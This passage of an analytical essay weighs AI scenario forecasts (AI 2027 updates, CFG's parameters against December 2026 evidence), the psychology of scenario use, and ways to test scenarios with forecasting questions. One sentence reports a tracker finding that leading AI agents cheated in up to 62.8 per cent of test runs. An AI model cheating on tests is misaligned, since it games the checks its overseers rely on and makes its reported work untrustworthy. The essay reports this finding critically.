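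METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. (Attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI gives a similar figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74.) They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to have, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028.

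Less than three months before this revision, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a probability below 4 per cent to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the 1.7 is correct, that forecast's Brier score is at least (1 − 0.04)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But the 1.7 is itself an estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. At the low end, the forecast would have scored well.

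Other observers reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks people should have revised their dates months earlier instead of waiting for METR. The group's estimates moved from 2027 as the most likely year to later dates and back within 20 months. Large changes are right when the evidence is strong, but a forecaster who reverses direction this often may be giving too much weight to the latest result. This one episode is not enough to show whether the group's changes were justified.

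The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. If governments agreed on limits in spring 2027 and no such AI appeared, the forecast would be void rather than wrong. It is in effect a forecast for a world without binding rules. The group hopes to change that, and calls for a pause followed by an international agreement.

### CFG's parameters in December 2026

Comparing CFG's nine parameters with events can show which of its scenarios the world now resembles, but it cannot score CFG's work. The last two rows of the table are thresholds that CFG considered but treated as consequences of the nine parameters.

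| Parameter | Status |
|---|---|
| **Economically useful agents** | Probably met |
| **Automated AI R&D** | Probably unmet |
| **Guardrails against misuse** | Unclear |
| **Scalable alignment** | Unmet |
| **Narrow US lead over China** | Met |
| **Clear front-runner** | Unmet |
| **Powerful open-weight models** | Unclear, probably unmet |
| **Escalating US-China rivalry** | Unmet on public evidence |
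| **Multilateral AI safety agreement** | Unmet |
| *More than a billion weekly users* | Met |
| *US unemployment up five points because of AI* | Unmet |

The best evidence on agents comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3 per cent of the projects. The best agent had managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Most of these projects are harder than the routine tasks in CFG's definition, which supports a rating of "met". Whether agents work "reliably" is in doubt, because Gray Swan's "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026) found that leading agents cheated in between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent of test runs, depending on the model.

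The threefold speed-up that CFG requires for automated research is at the top of METR's range for Anthropic. But CFG counts what AI could do even if nobody uses it that way, and companies have stronger models than the ones they release. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so this status could change soon.

CFG's guardrails have to prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a change of more than 3 per cent in an election result. No publicly known case has caused that many deaths or that much damage, and effects on election results are very hard to measure. Perhaps nobody capable has seriously tried to get past the guardrails, so the lack of known cases does not show that they work. The evidence on alignment is clearer. Lifland and his co-authors think companies are "not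 on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

The two parameters about leads are the easiest to settle. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four months behind, though it suspects the true gap is larger. The top American companies are within about two months of each other.

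Open-weight models show the weakness of a threshold based on computing power. There is no public evidence that anyone has released an open-weight model trained with more than CFG's limit of 10²⁷ operations, but American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good enough, as The Record reported in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026). CFG cared about this parameter because open-weight models make misuse easier, and they can do so well below the threshold.

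Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced the kind of big project that the rivalry parameter requires. But in CFG's *Arms race* scenario the projects start in secret in 2026, so an outside observer would probably also have judged this condition unmet at first.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), so one company's products alone meet the uptake threshold, unless many people have several accounts. US unemployment, however, was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026), so there is no sign of a five-point rise caused by AI.

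Together, these results show a problem in CFG's method. AI research is not yet automated by CFG's standard, and nobody has solved alignment. The alignment rule removes this combination, so the published rules exclude the world as it is in December 2026. CFG could answer that its parameters describe whole storylines into the 2030s and that the present is only one stage in them. That is fair, but it means that officials cannot predict their future by looking up today's values in the table.

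### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Scenarios might improve decisions even if they forecast badly, so researchers have tested how they affect the people who use them. One discouraging finding is that listing the ways something can happen makes it seem more likely. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent.

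Detailed scenarios also inflate experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, described exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. Specialists gave probabilities for several broad outcomes, only one of which could happen, and then worked through detailed scenarios for each. This raised their probabilities to a total of well over 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. This is a problem for scenario planners, because foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, and open-minded people are the most likely to take a set of scenarios seriously.

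The same could happen to a minister who reads about AI. In an invented example, the minister might put the chance of an armed conflict over AI between the United States and China by 2032 at 10 per cent. After reading separate stories about Taiwan, a bombed data centre, a cyberattack and a drone accident, the minister might give each 5 per cent, or 20 per cent in total. A simple remedy is to list outcomes that exclude each other, add "something else", and make the probabilities sum to 100 per cent. Readers of scenario sets are seldom asked to do this.

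Other studies found benefits. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which usually helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning weakened framing bias, which makes people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. Tetlock himself found that imagining how history could have gone otherwise made experts less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that they had known the outcome all along.

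These findings are compatible because scenarios make people less sure of the future they expect, which helps those who were too sure of it and harms those who already gave unlikely events enough weight. Most participants in the studies that found benefits were students making decisions on paper, so the results only modestly support the claim that scenarios help governments.

### Preparation and how to test it

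Scenario writers usually reply that they want to prepare people, not predict events. CFG and the organisers of RAND's exercises both say so explicitly. The reply is reasonable, since a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down, and it isn't judged by how accurately it predicts fires.

The claim that scenarios prepare people is factual and could be tested. Researchers could randomly assign half of a set of groups of officials to work through AI scenarios, and the other half to spend the same time on an ordinary briefing. Weeks later, all the groups would face a simulated crisis, and judges who did not know which preparation each group had received would rate their decisions. Scenario planners promise more than recall of what people have practised, so the crisis should not appear in any of the scenarios.

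Researchers could test scenarios more cheaply by studying real events. For example, they could check whether governments that had used scenarios about dependence on American AI had a second supplier ready when the US government cut off access to Mythos in June 2026, and whether they had recorded beforehand that the scenarios were the reason. Without such a record, officials will tend to credit the scenarios for decisions they would have made anyway, as the people involved in Shell's success may have done.

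Such a test would also have to count the cost of preparing for things that do not happen. A government with money to prepare for only two of CFG's ten endings has to choose, and the choice depends on how likely each ending is. Readers who use the scenarios to prepare therefore still need probabilities, which they have to supply themselves.

### Tying forecasts to scenarios

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasting in "A Better Crystal Ball", a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Planners would write several scenarios, then look for short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario the world was approaching. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this the same year with Foretell, a public forecasting site whose users answered questions that experts had linked to larger trends.

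Suppose an official gives enforced common rules on AI by 2035 a 20 per cent chance. The official also thinks Washington and Beijing have a 40 per cent chance of agreeing by mid-2027 on what counts as an AI incident if the world is heading for such rules, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. If they agree, the chance of common rules rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.08) = 50 per cent. If they do not, it falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14 per cent. The numbers are invented, and choosing them is harder than doing the arithmetic, but once they are written down others can dispute them. A question does not help to tell scenarios apart if its answer is equally likely in all of them, however important it sounds.

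An AI Digest survey collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* describes the survey as a way to track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. Forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81, but they predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Either result alone would have led readers to the wrong conclusion about the overall pace of AI.

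Readers can also write questions to test a scenario after it is published. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which expected AGI by 2027. Three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for the essay's political argument, because a lead is hard to turn into dominance if anyone can download the models behind it. The scorecard also lists what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the grading standards later.

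Labour used to be the main obstacle, since a set of scenarios may need hundreds of questions and good forecasters are scarce, but AI is removing it. AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026). The gap had been 20 points a year before the spring round.

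These contests use questions that resolve within weeks or months. A system could be excellent at predicting whether American and Chinese officials will meet in March and still be no better than anyone else at predicting whether there will be a treaty by 2035. Its treaty forecast will not be scored for another nine years.
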